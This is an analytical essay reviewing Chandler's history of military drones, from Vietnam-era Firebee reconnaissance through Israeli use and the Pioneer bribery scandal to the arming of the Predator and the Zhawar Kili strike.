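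Elder's report is better evidence than the crash totals for Chandler's claim that people's decisions shaped these flights. In one case, faulty readings showed a drone diving at 500 feet when it was probably flying normally. Its operator pulled it up to 4,000 feet, where a missile hit it. In another case, two Navy pilots mistook a drone for a North Vietnamese MiG and shot it down while its operator tried to steer it away. The operator also sent a warning, but it arrived too late.

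### Who was in the picture

Chandler begins her discussion of aerial photographs with Cuba. In February 1963 John Hughes, a government image analyst, went on national television to show that the Soviet missiles were gone. She argues that he presented the photographs as if they needed no explanation. But Hughes spent an hour and twenty minutes explaining them, so viewers could hardly have missed that the pictures needed interpretation.

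Her reading of two photographs from October 1968 is more persuasive. Both are long strips of film that Wagner, the former Ryan publicist, printed in his 1982 book on the drones. One shows thatched roofs, ponds and fields, with anti-aircraft guns near the top. Wagner then prints two enlargements, the first showing the guns and the neighbouring fields, and the second showing only the guns, numbered one to seven. Chandler points out that the cropping removes the connection between the guns and the village.

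The final enlargement leaves out the village houses, which anyone deciding whether to bomb the guns would need to know about. An analyst counting guns has to crop the picture, and Wagner didn't hide the village, since he printed the whole strip. Chandler doesn't show that anyone made a decision from the cropped version, so the example shows only how information could disappear.

The second strip was taken after a drone's altitude control failed. The drone flew at about 150 feet instead of 1,500 and passed under a power line, and its camera caught people on the road looking up. Wagner called the picture "truly spectacular" and described the people as "natives in coolie hats". For Chandler, the picture contradicts the idea of a hidden observer, because the people on the road could see the drone, while anyone looking at the photograph can't. Elder's report has a similar picture of people inspecting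 the wreck of an American B-52 bomber in North Vietnam. He recommends it as an example of the camera's quality because the people are so easy to make out.

James Mulligan, a US Navy captain held prisoner in Hanoi, was standing in the prison compound on Christmas Day when a drone flew over. He "just stood and smiled up at it", he said later, in case somebody looking at the picture recognised him. However the word "unmanned" may have affected newspaper readers, Mulligan assumed that a person would look at the drone's pictures.

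Chandler connects these photographs to the German legal theorist Carl Schmitt, who argued that a side with overwhelmingly superior weapons comes to treat its enemy as a criminal instead of an equal. She thinks reconnaissance from above helped create this kind of inequality. North Vietnam fits this argument poorly, because it had missiles, fighters and thousands of guns. Late in 1965 it shot down 16 of 24 high-altitude drones, and some American officers suspected that its gunners used the drones for target practice.

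### A secret from whom?

Elder writes that the North Vietnamese were "undoubtedly familiar with the dwarf aircraft", and a photograph from December 1969 shows a drone intact on one of their airfields. Most Americans knew much less about the drones. In January 1967, *Aviation Week* published the first American photograph of a new Soviet air-to-air missile, under the wing of a MiG. A drone had taken the photograph, but Chandler says the pictures circulated without any mention of the drone flights.

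Chandler is right that the secrecy worked better at home than in Vietnam, but information leaked at home too. A journalist exposed the operation in November 1964, two days after the story about the drone shot down over China, and the public reaction was again muted. In January 1968 the White Sands missile range accidentally included the code name Firefly in a press release.

In August 1969 a drone on a test flight came down at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists had built the first atomic bomb. After three hours in the air, warning lights showed a control failure, and the ground crew could only release the parachute. The drone drifted, dripping fuel, over the main plutonium processing plant and landed inside the laboratory's fence. Reporters climbed trees to get a better look. The *Albuquerque Journal* ran the headline "Secret Something Falls to the Earth", and the Air Force had to admit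 that it had a reconnaissance drone. It didn't officially confirm the flights over Vietnam until 1973.

### Omaha against Saigon

Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, also ran the drones, and its planners near Omaha chose their routes. The commanders fighting the air war from Saigon wanted to choose the routes themselves. In December 1970 they asked for pictures of an airfield at Vinh, in North Vietnam, where they suspected a MiG was threatening American bombers. Nine days later they still had none. The planners blamed the weather and said one centre had to balance the needs of everyone who used the drones.

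A faster procedure began in January 1971, but planners still needed urgent requests at least six hours before take-off, partly because crews had to reprogram the drones. That November, General John Lavelle, Vogt's predecessor, called the system "cumbersome, time consuming". General Creighton Abrams, the American commander in Vietnam, sided with the commanders in Omaha.

The dispute affected what the drones photographed and what counted as a miss. During Linebacker II they covered 40 per cent of all their targets but only 25 per cent of those that mattered to commanders in Vietnam. Washington had ordered daily pictures of railway lines, which took at least two drones a day. Omaha had also started listing extra targets up to three miles from each route, so that the people examining the film would recognise them if a drone strayed. It apparently never explained this to Saigon, where analysts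 counted the extra targets as misses. Two more flights were wasted because an intelligence agency supplied the wrong street address for Hanoi's Bac Mai hospital.

### Why the Air Force gave them up

The last drones left Southeast Asia in 1975. In 1976 the Air Force moved its reconnaissance drones from Strategic Air Command to Tactical Air Command, which ran the fighters. The unit that flew them closed in March 1979, and by 1980 the main funding for pilotless aircraft had fallen to zero.

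Whitmore blames the rivalry between the two commands. Bomber officers had dominated the Air Force since the 1950s, fighter officers gained ground during Vietnam, and each group wanted money for its own aircraft. Drones helped neither side win, and no senior general championed them. Officers also worried that a drone posting would hurt their careers. In a 1980 government survey on pilotless aircraft, people often named "pro-pilot bias" as the reason for the lack of progress.

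This supports Chandler's claim that institutional conflict decided which drones survived, without relying on any theory of media. It also suggests that her case would be stronger if she put less weight on failure, because a political explanation is needed when an Air Force abandons a drone its commanders had fought to control, but not when it abandons one that doesn't work.

The rivalry can't be the whole explanation, though. Ehrhard gives more weight to satellites, which by the 1970s could send back pictures in nearly real time while most drones still carried film. In 1974 the National Reconnaissance Office, the secret agency that had paid for the drones, handed them over to the Air Force, which then had to fund them from its own shrinking budget. Fighter generals weren't always hostile to drones either. The head of Tactical Air Command had "wanted no part of unmanned aircraft" in 1962,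 but Lavelle and Vogt complained a decade later that they couldn't get enough of them. They wanted a wartime tool under their own control, and the war was over by 1976.

Whitmore and Schuster both think secrecy hurt the drones as well. It had helped Ryan and Big Safari build them quickly, outside the usual approval process, but it also meant that when the budget cuts came, few senior officers knew what the drones had done in Vietnam.

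## From Vietnam through Israel to the armed Predator

William Wagner wrote his history of the Vietnam reconnaissance drones in the 1970s, but Pentagon officials suggested that he postpone it indefinitely, and it came out only in 1982. Its editor, Benjamin Schemmer, wrote at the time that "not one U.S. remotely piloted vehicle is operational". Ryan, by then called Teledyne Ryan, was still building the Firebee, but only as a target.

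The Air Force had spent much of the 1970s trying to adapt its drones for use against the Soviet Union in Europe. The BGM-34, a relative of the Firebee, carried two Maverick missiles decades before anyone armed a Predator. Ehrhard thinks the Air Force had good reasons to stop. An enemy could jam a drone's radio link, the aircraft cost far more than enthusiasts had promised, and stealth bombers and cruise missiles were better at the dangerous missions. He doubts that spending the same money on drones would have produced a similar breakthrough. If he's right, the gap that Schemmer described had technical as well as political causes.

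### A spy plane sold as a target

Israel kept flying American drones through these years. In 1971, the year after its officers visited San Diego and watched Ryan's comedy about crashes, it bought the 124I, a reconnaissance version of the Firebee. Ryan gave the aircraft a target drone's model number and applied to the State Department to export it as a target. Ray Ballweg, who had first suggested using the Firebee as a spy plane, now ran Ryan's Washington office and handled the paperwork. The department approved the sale even though Ballweg, according to Schwanhausser, had "openly explained" that the 124I was a military reconnaissance aircraft.

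According to Wagner and Sloan, the former Ryan employees, the State Department considered reconnaissance drones "nonpolitical" because they were unmanned, and defensive because they were unarmed. This may be the best evidence in Chandler's dissertation that the word "unmanned" had consequences of its own, since the lack of a pilot apparently made a spy plane easier to export. But the explanation comes from the seller's side, and the false label can't have fooled the department, because Ballweg had told it the truth.

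In the 1973 war Israel used the drones over heavily defended areas such as the Suez Canal. Only two still worked after the war, and Israel bought more the next year, as the US Air Force had done after losing many drones in Vietnam. Many Israeli pilots had also been killed or captured after Egyptian and Syrian missiles hit their planes, and in 1974 the Israeli Air Force's journal recommended using drones to avoid risking more pilots.

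Ehrhard describes how Israel also sent ordinary target drones, American-made Chukars, towards Egyptian missile sites in 1973. The radar crews mistook them for an attacking formation and switched on their radars, which let radar-homing missiles flying behind the drones hit the sites.

### The Bekaa Valley

In the spring of 1981, Syria and Israel were in a stand-off over Syrian missiles in Lebanon, and Israel was using pilotless aircraft to watch the missiles. In May, NZPA-Reuter's *Syrians down Israeli drone* reported that Israel had lost its third drone in about a month.

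On 9 June 1982 Israel attacked the missile batteries in the Bekaa Valley. In about two hours it destroyed most of them, along with at least 22 Syrian aircraft, and lost very little. Chandler's dissertation draws on two military writers on the drones' role. Rebecca Grant writes that Israel kept at least two drones in the air at all times, sending back video that showed where the batteries were. Ralph Sanders describes other drones that gave off false signals, so that Syrian crews fired most of their missiles at them. Israeli fighters then struck while the crews were reloading.

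Many military historians treat this battle as the start of modern drone warfare and Israel as its inventor. Chandler wants to complicate that account, and points out that Israel was also flying two American drones, the 124I and the Chukar. She is right to include them, although Ehrhard says the decoys of 1982 were Israeli-made. But the live pictures impressed American officers most, and those came from the Mastiff and the Scout, small propeller-driven aircraft with no real connection to the Firebee. Washington Monthly traces the Israeli programme to Al Ellis, an American engineer who was living in Tel Aviv when the 1973 war broke out.

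### Pioneer and the two kinds of corruption

American forces, on standby nearby while the United States negotiated a ceasefire in Lebanon, began trying to get the video drone soon after the battle. In December 1986, the columnists Anderson and Van Atta (1986) reported in *Flying Drone* that the Pentagon and the CIA had nearly $3 billion worth of drones in development or in use, some already spying over El Salvador and Nicaragua.

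The US Army was building its own drone, Aquila, to spot targets for artillery. Congress cancelled it in 1988, after 14 years and $1.2 billion, because the Army still couldn't make it fly properly. One designer close to the project told Washington Monthly that the Israelis wanted to defend their country, while the American military was "interested in defending their budgets". The Navy instead bought an Israeli design, the Pioneer, which it tested in 1985 and used in the 1991 Gulf War.

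Chandler's book, unlike her dissertation, has a whole chapter on the Pioneer, much of it about bribery. Beryl Pong, reviewing the book for Society and Space, describes the affair as the largest military corruption case the FBI had prosecuted. The purchase took place several years before 1991, the date Pong gives. 1991 was the year Melvyn Paisley, a former assistant secretary of the Navy, pleaded guilty to corruption that included the Pioneer contract.

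This is evidence that something other than merit affected which drone the Navy bought. It's weaker evidence that the Navy would have bought something else, or nothing, if everyone had been honest, because the Israeli aircraft had just done well in a war and the main American alternative didn't work. The FBI's investigation also covered many contracts unrelated to drones, so we can learn more from the bribery about how the Pentagon bought weapons in the 1980s than about unmanned aircraft.

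Chandler uses the Pioneer case to challenge the habit of treating corruption as a problem of developing countries. She draws on the anthropologist Akhil Gupta, who studied how people in India talk about corrupt officials. She also uses "corruption" in the computing sense of a damaged file. Drone history, she writes, is "like a faulty data file" in which a readable story of technical advance has overwritten the politics. She considers the drone's live pictures corrupted too, and calls the claim to see everything "error-prone and ultimately undecipherable".

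Hall considers this one of the book's most interesting chapters. She writes in her review that the Pioneer episode, which histories of drones often leave out, adds something important to the genealogy of the drone strike. She also likes the double meaning of "corruption" because it connects the scandal to the book's larger theme of failure.

The double meaning is clever, but it joins two largely unrelated problems. Particular people commit bribery, while an unclear picture comes from the limits of the camera or the viewer, and the Navy would have had the same pictures without the bribery. "Undecipherable" is also too strong for the Bekaa Valley, where Israeli crews deciphered the video well enough to find the missile batteries. A narrower claim is more convincing, that video can show where something is without showing who somebody is, which became a serious problem once the drone's targets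 were individual people.

The chapter also discusses a 1986 CIA report on drones in the Lebanon war. According to Pong's summary, Chandler argues that the American military later adopted the report's tactics and presented them as legitimate targeted killing instead of terrorism. *How the Reagan-Era CIA Predicted Our Drone Dystopia* (Rawnsley, 2016) describes what is probably the same report, which predicted that both armies and terrorists would use drones for "attack missions". Chandler has a fair point about labels, since the name for a killing by drone seems to depend on who sends the drone. This doesn't show that the report influenced the people who armed the Predator, and the records of that decision point to the influence of a different war.

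### Karem's aircraft

The Predator wasn't developed from the Pioneer, though the Israeli drones helped to create American demand and Pong writes that they led to a prototype of the Predator. Its designer was Abraham Karem, a former Israeli aeronautical engineer who had moved to the United States. According to the CIA's *Early Evolution of Predator*, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA hired his company to build Amber, a drone that could fly for more than 30 hours. The Pentagon cancelled Amber, the company went bankrupt, and Karem sold the design to General Atomics, a Californian defence contractor. AirVectors, an aviation website, dates the cancellation to 1990 and says that budgets were falling and that Karem's abrasive manner didn't help. Karem had already started on a simpler version for foreign buyers, the Gnat 750.

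General Atomics had its own earlier drone called the Predator, a cheap flying bomb that it displayed at an air show in 1988 and then abandoned. The company later gave the name to an enlarged descendant of Karem's aircraft.

The war in Bosnia revived the design. The National Security Archive's *Predator* (2014), a collection of documents gathered by the journalist Richard Whittle, explains that in early 1993 President Clinton complained that nobody could find the Serb guns shelling Sarajevo. The CIA bought two Gnats. In July John Deutch, a senior Pentagon official, asked for a bigger drone that could fly 500 miles from its base, watch a target for at least 24 hours and send back pictures while its crew flew it by satellite. The Predator first flew a year later.

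The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists GPS and two kinds of satellite link on the Predator. The crews in Vietnam, whose drones often strayed off course, would have welcomed both. The best argument for an ordinary technical explanation of drone history is that even generals who strongly supported drones couldn't have given the Lightning Bug a satellite navigation system that didn't exist yet.

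Even with GPS, the Predator needed backers, because it was slow and lighter than a small car, and it crashed. The Air Force took over the Bosnian flights in September 1996 and lost one of its three Predators within a month. Army commanders complained that the drone was hardly ever in the air. General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff, wanted it anyway, because his last reconnaissance jets were retiring and he thought the Army was the wrong service to fly drones. Jerry Lewis, a California congressman who supported the Predator, helped Fogleman take control of it from the Navy. In 1998 the Pentagon gave the programme to Big Safari, the office that had put cameras in the first Firebees.

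### The missile and the film of bin Laden

Chandler's dissertation describes how a Predator filmed a man thought to be Osama bin Laden in 2000, how the Air Force tested the aircraft with Hellfire missiles in 2001, and how Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld then spoke of its "different lethality". This order makes it look as if officials armed the Predator because they had seen bin Laden and been unable to shoot him.

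Documents show that the Air Force planned to arm the Predator months before the drone filmed bin Laden in September 2000. General John Jumper, who ran the Air Force's fighters, announced on 1 May that he would arm it, and *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle 2011) dates his formal order to 21 June. Jumper was thinking of the 1999 air war in Kosovo, where officers watching a Serbian tank on a Predator's video had to describe the landscape over the radio until a pilot could find it. In three weeks, Big Safari had added a laser to mark targets for other aircraft, and Jumper called a missile "the next logical step". Whittle wrote the paper for the Air Force Association's institute and calls the result an Air Force success story, so he might give the CIA too little credit, but the May announcement is recorded in a dated cable.

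Arming the Predator may have been a logical step, but it came close to violating a 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union that banned ground-launched cruise missiles with ranges of roughly 300 to 3,400 miles. A State Department lawyer concluded that an armed Predator counted as such a missile, which was a reasonable reading. Ehrhard reports that American negotiators had tried and failed to exempt unmanned aircraft that return to base, and that the military's chief negotiator saw no way to read the treaty as allowing such aircraft. Jumper offered to fight the ruling. Then Richard Clarke, of the National Security Council staff, argued that a cruise missile has a warhead, whereas the Predator only carried missiles and was supposed to return and land. The Pentagon cleared the tests in December 2000, and its written justification is still secret.

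By the summer of 2001, the White House wanted armed Predators for a possible attack on bin Laden. On 11 July, the Air Force wrote to ten members of Congress that it was moving $2.275 million to complete the "Hellfire demonstration". According to the National Security Archive, the letters left out the real purpose. Hiding a plan to kill someone behind a technical description fits Chandler's idea of disavowal better than most of her own examples do.

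Politics also affected where the crew flew the aircraft from. The team that filmed bin Laden had worked from a US base in Germany. Whittle explains in Breaking Defense that somebody now had to pull the trigger on American soil, and that moving the controls led to the intercontinental data link that the Air Force still uses. Engineers extended the distance between the crew and its target because officials needed the trigger to be in a different country, although people often treat that distance as something that technology made possible.

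### Three men at Zhawar Kili

The Predator first fired in combat on 7 October 2001, the opening night of the war in Afghanistan. Its crew followed the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, from his house in Kandahar to a compound in the countryside. General Tommy Franks of the US Army ordered the shot, which destroyed a vehicle and killed, in Whittle's words, "a couple of men assumed to be Omar's bodyguards".

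Chandler begins her dissertation with a later strike, on 4 February 2002, when a Predator flown for the CIA killed three men near Zhawar Kili, an old guerrilla base in eastern Afghanistan that American aircraft had already bombed heavily. Officials said one of the men was tall and the others seemed to treat him with respect, which suggested he might be bin Laden. Relatives and neighbours said the dead were poor local men collecting scrap metal.

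A week later the *New York Times* ran the headline "U.S. Troops Search for Clues To Victims of Missile Strike". The next day the *Los Angeles Times* reported that officials denied killing civilians. The *Washington Times* reported that the strike had probably killed a senior terrorist, now thought to be a finance official.

The Americans decided to kill a man without knowing who he was. They judged him by his height and by how his companions behaved, and tried to identify him after he was dead. Chandler is right that the video couldn't show who he was, since a tall man whom others respect looks much the same whether he leads a terrorist network or a group of scrap collectors. The public record doesn't show which official gave the final approval. Newspapers called it a CIA strike, but an Air Force unit flew the agency's armed Predators until May 2002, so the crew were probably Air Force.

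It is less clear how much depended on the aircraft being unmanned. A pilot in a jet could have bombed the same three men on the same description. But the Predator let observers watch people long enough to form a theory about them, and because it carried a missile, the observers could act on that theory at once.

Chandler ends the dissertation with a military video from Baghdad, dated April 2008, in which men fire guns in a car park before a Hellfire missile kills two of them. According to the video's title, "soldiers" fired the missile, so the Defense Department didn't always hide the people behind its drones. Chandler thinks the department chose this clip because the men were so obviously hostile. In the published version, the instrument readings are blacked out and there is no sound, so viewers can't tell who was talking to the crew when they decided to fire.

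The strike at Zhawar Kili also exposes a problem with Chandler's emphasis on failure. According to a commentary from the *Antipode* symposium, quoted by Rutgers University Press, today's failed experiments in drone warfare don't so much crash as "maim, kill, and destroy". This is a different sense of failure from a Firebee crash, in which something had broken and people had to come out and deal with it. At Zhawar Kili the aircraft, the camera and the missile all apparently worked, and a history of crashes can't explain a killing like that. Craig Jones's discussion of secrecy and Geoff Boyce's of the laws that protect those responsible, both in the symposium of Williams and colleagues, seem more useful here. Chandler's reply is mostly about her method and how the book developed, from a protest in 2002 to the pandemic in 2020.

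### Was there a line of progress?

"There is no smooth narrative of progress," Chandler writes in her book. This could mean that the armed Predator wasn't inevitable, that it didn't descend from a single line of aircraft, or that its makers didn't build on earlier work.

Chandler has good grounds for arguing that the armed Predator was not inevitable. In June 2000 Ehrhard, who knew this history as well as anyone, completed a dissertation in which he wrote that the Predator's "long-term viability remains in question". Jumper ordered it armed the same month. If the State Department's reading of the treaty had stood, the programme might have stopped. Some kind of armed drone was still likely to appear eventually, since the Air Force had already put missiles on a drone in the 1970s and the idea kept coming back.

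The Firebee, Karem's Amber and the Israeli aircraft behind the Pioneer were separate designs, and only Amber led to the Predator. This is a problem for any account that traces a direct line from the Firebee to the Hellfire strikes, but less so for Newcome's, which describes a family tree with branches.

The claim that progress wasn't cumulative is the weakest. The Gnat built on Amber, and the Predator built on the Gnat. In *A Drone Manifesto*, Chandler herself says that today's drones "differ significantly from earlier systems" in their digital computing, composite materials and satellite communications. These advances accumulated, though much of the work took place outside drone programmes.

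The Air Force didn't preserve its own experience of flying drones very well. When Fogleman set up its first Predator squadron in 1995, he called it the 11th Reconnaissance Squadron, after a unit of piloted jets he had flown with in Vietnam. The Air Force had also formed an 11th Tactical Drone Squadron in 1971.
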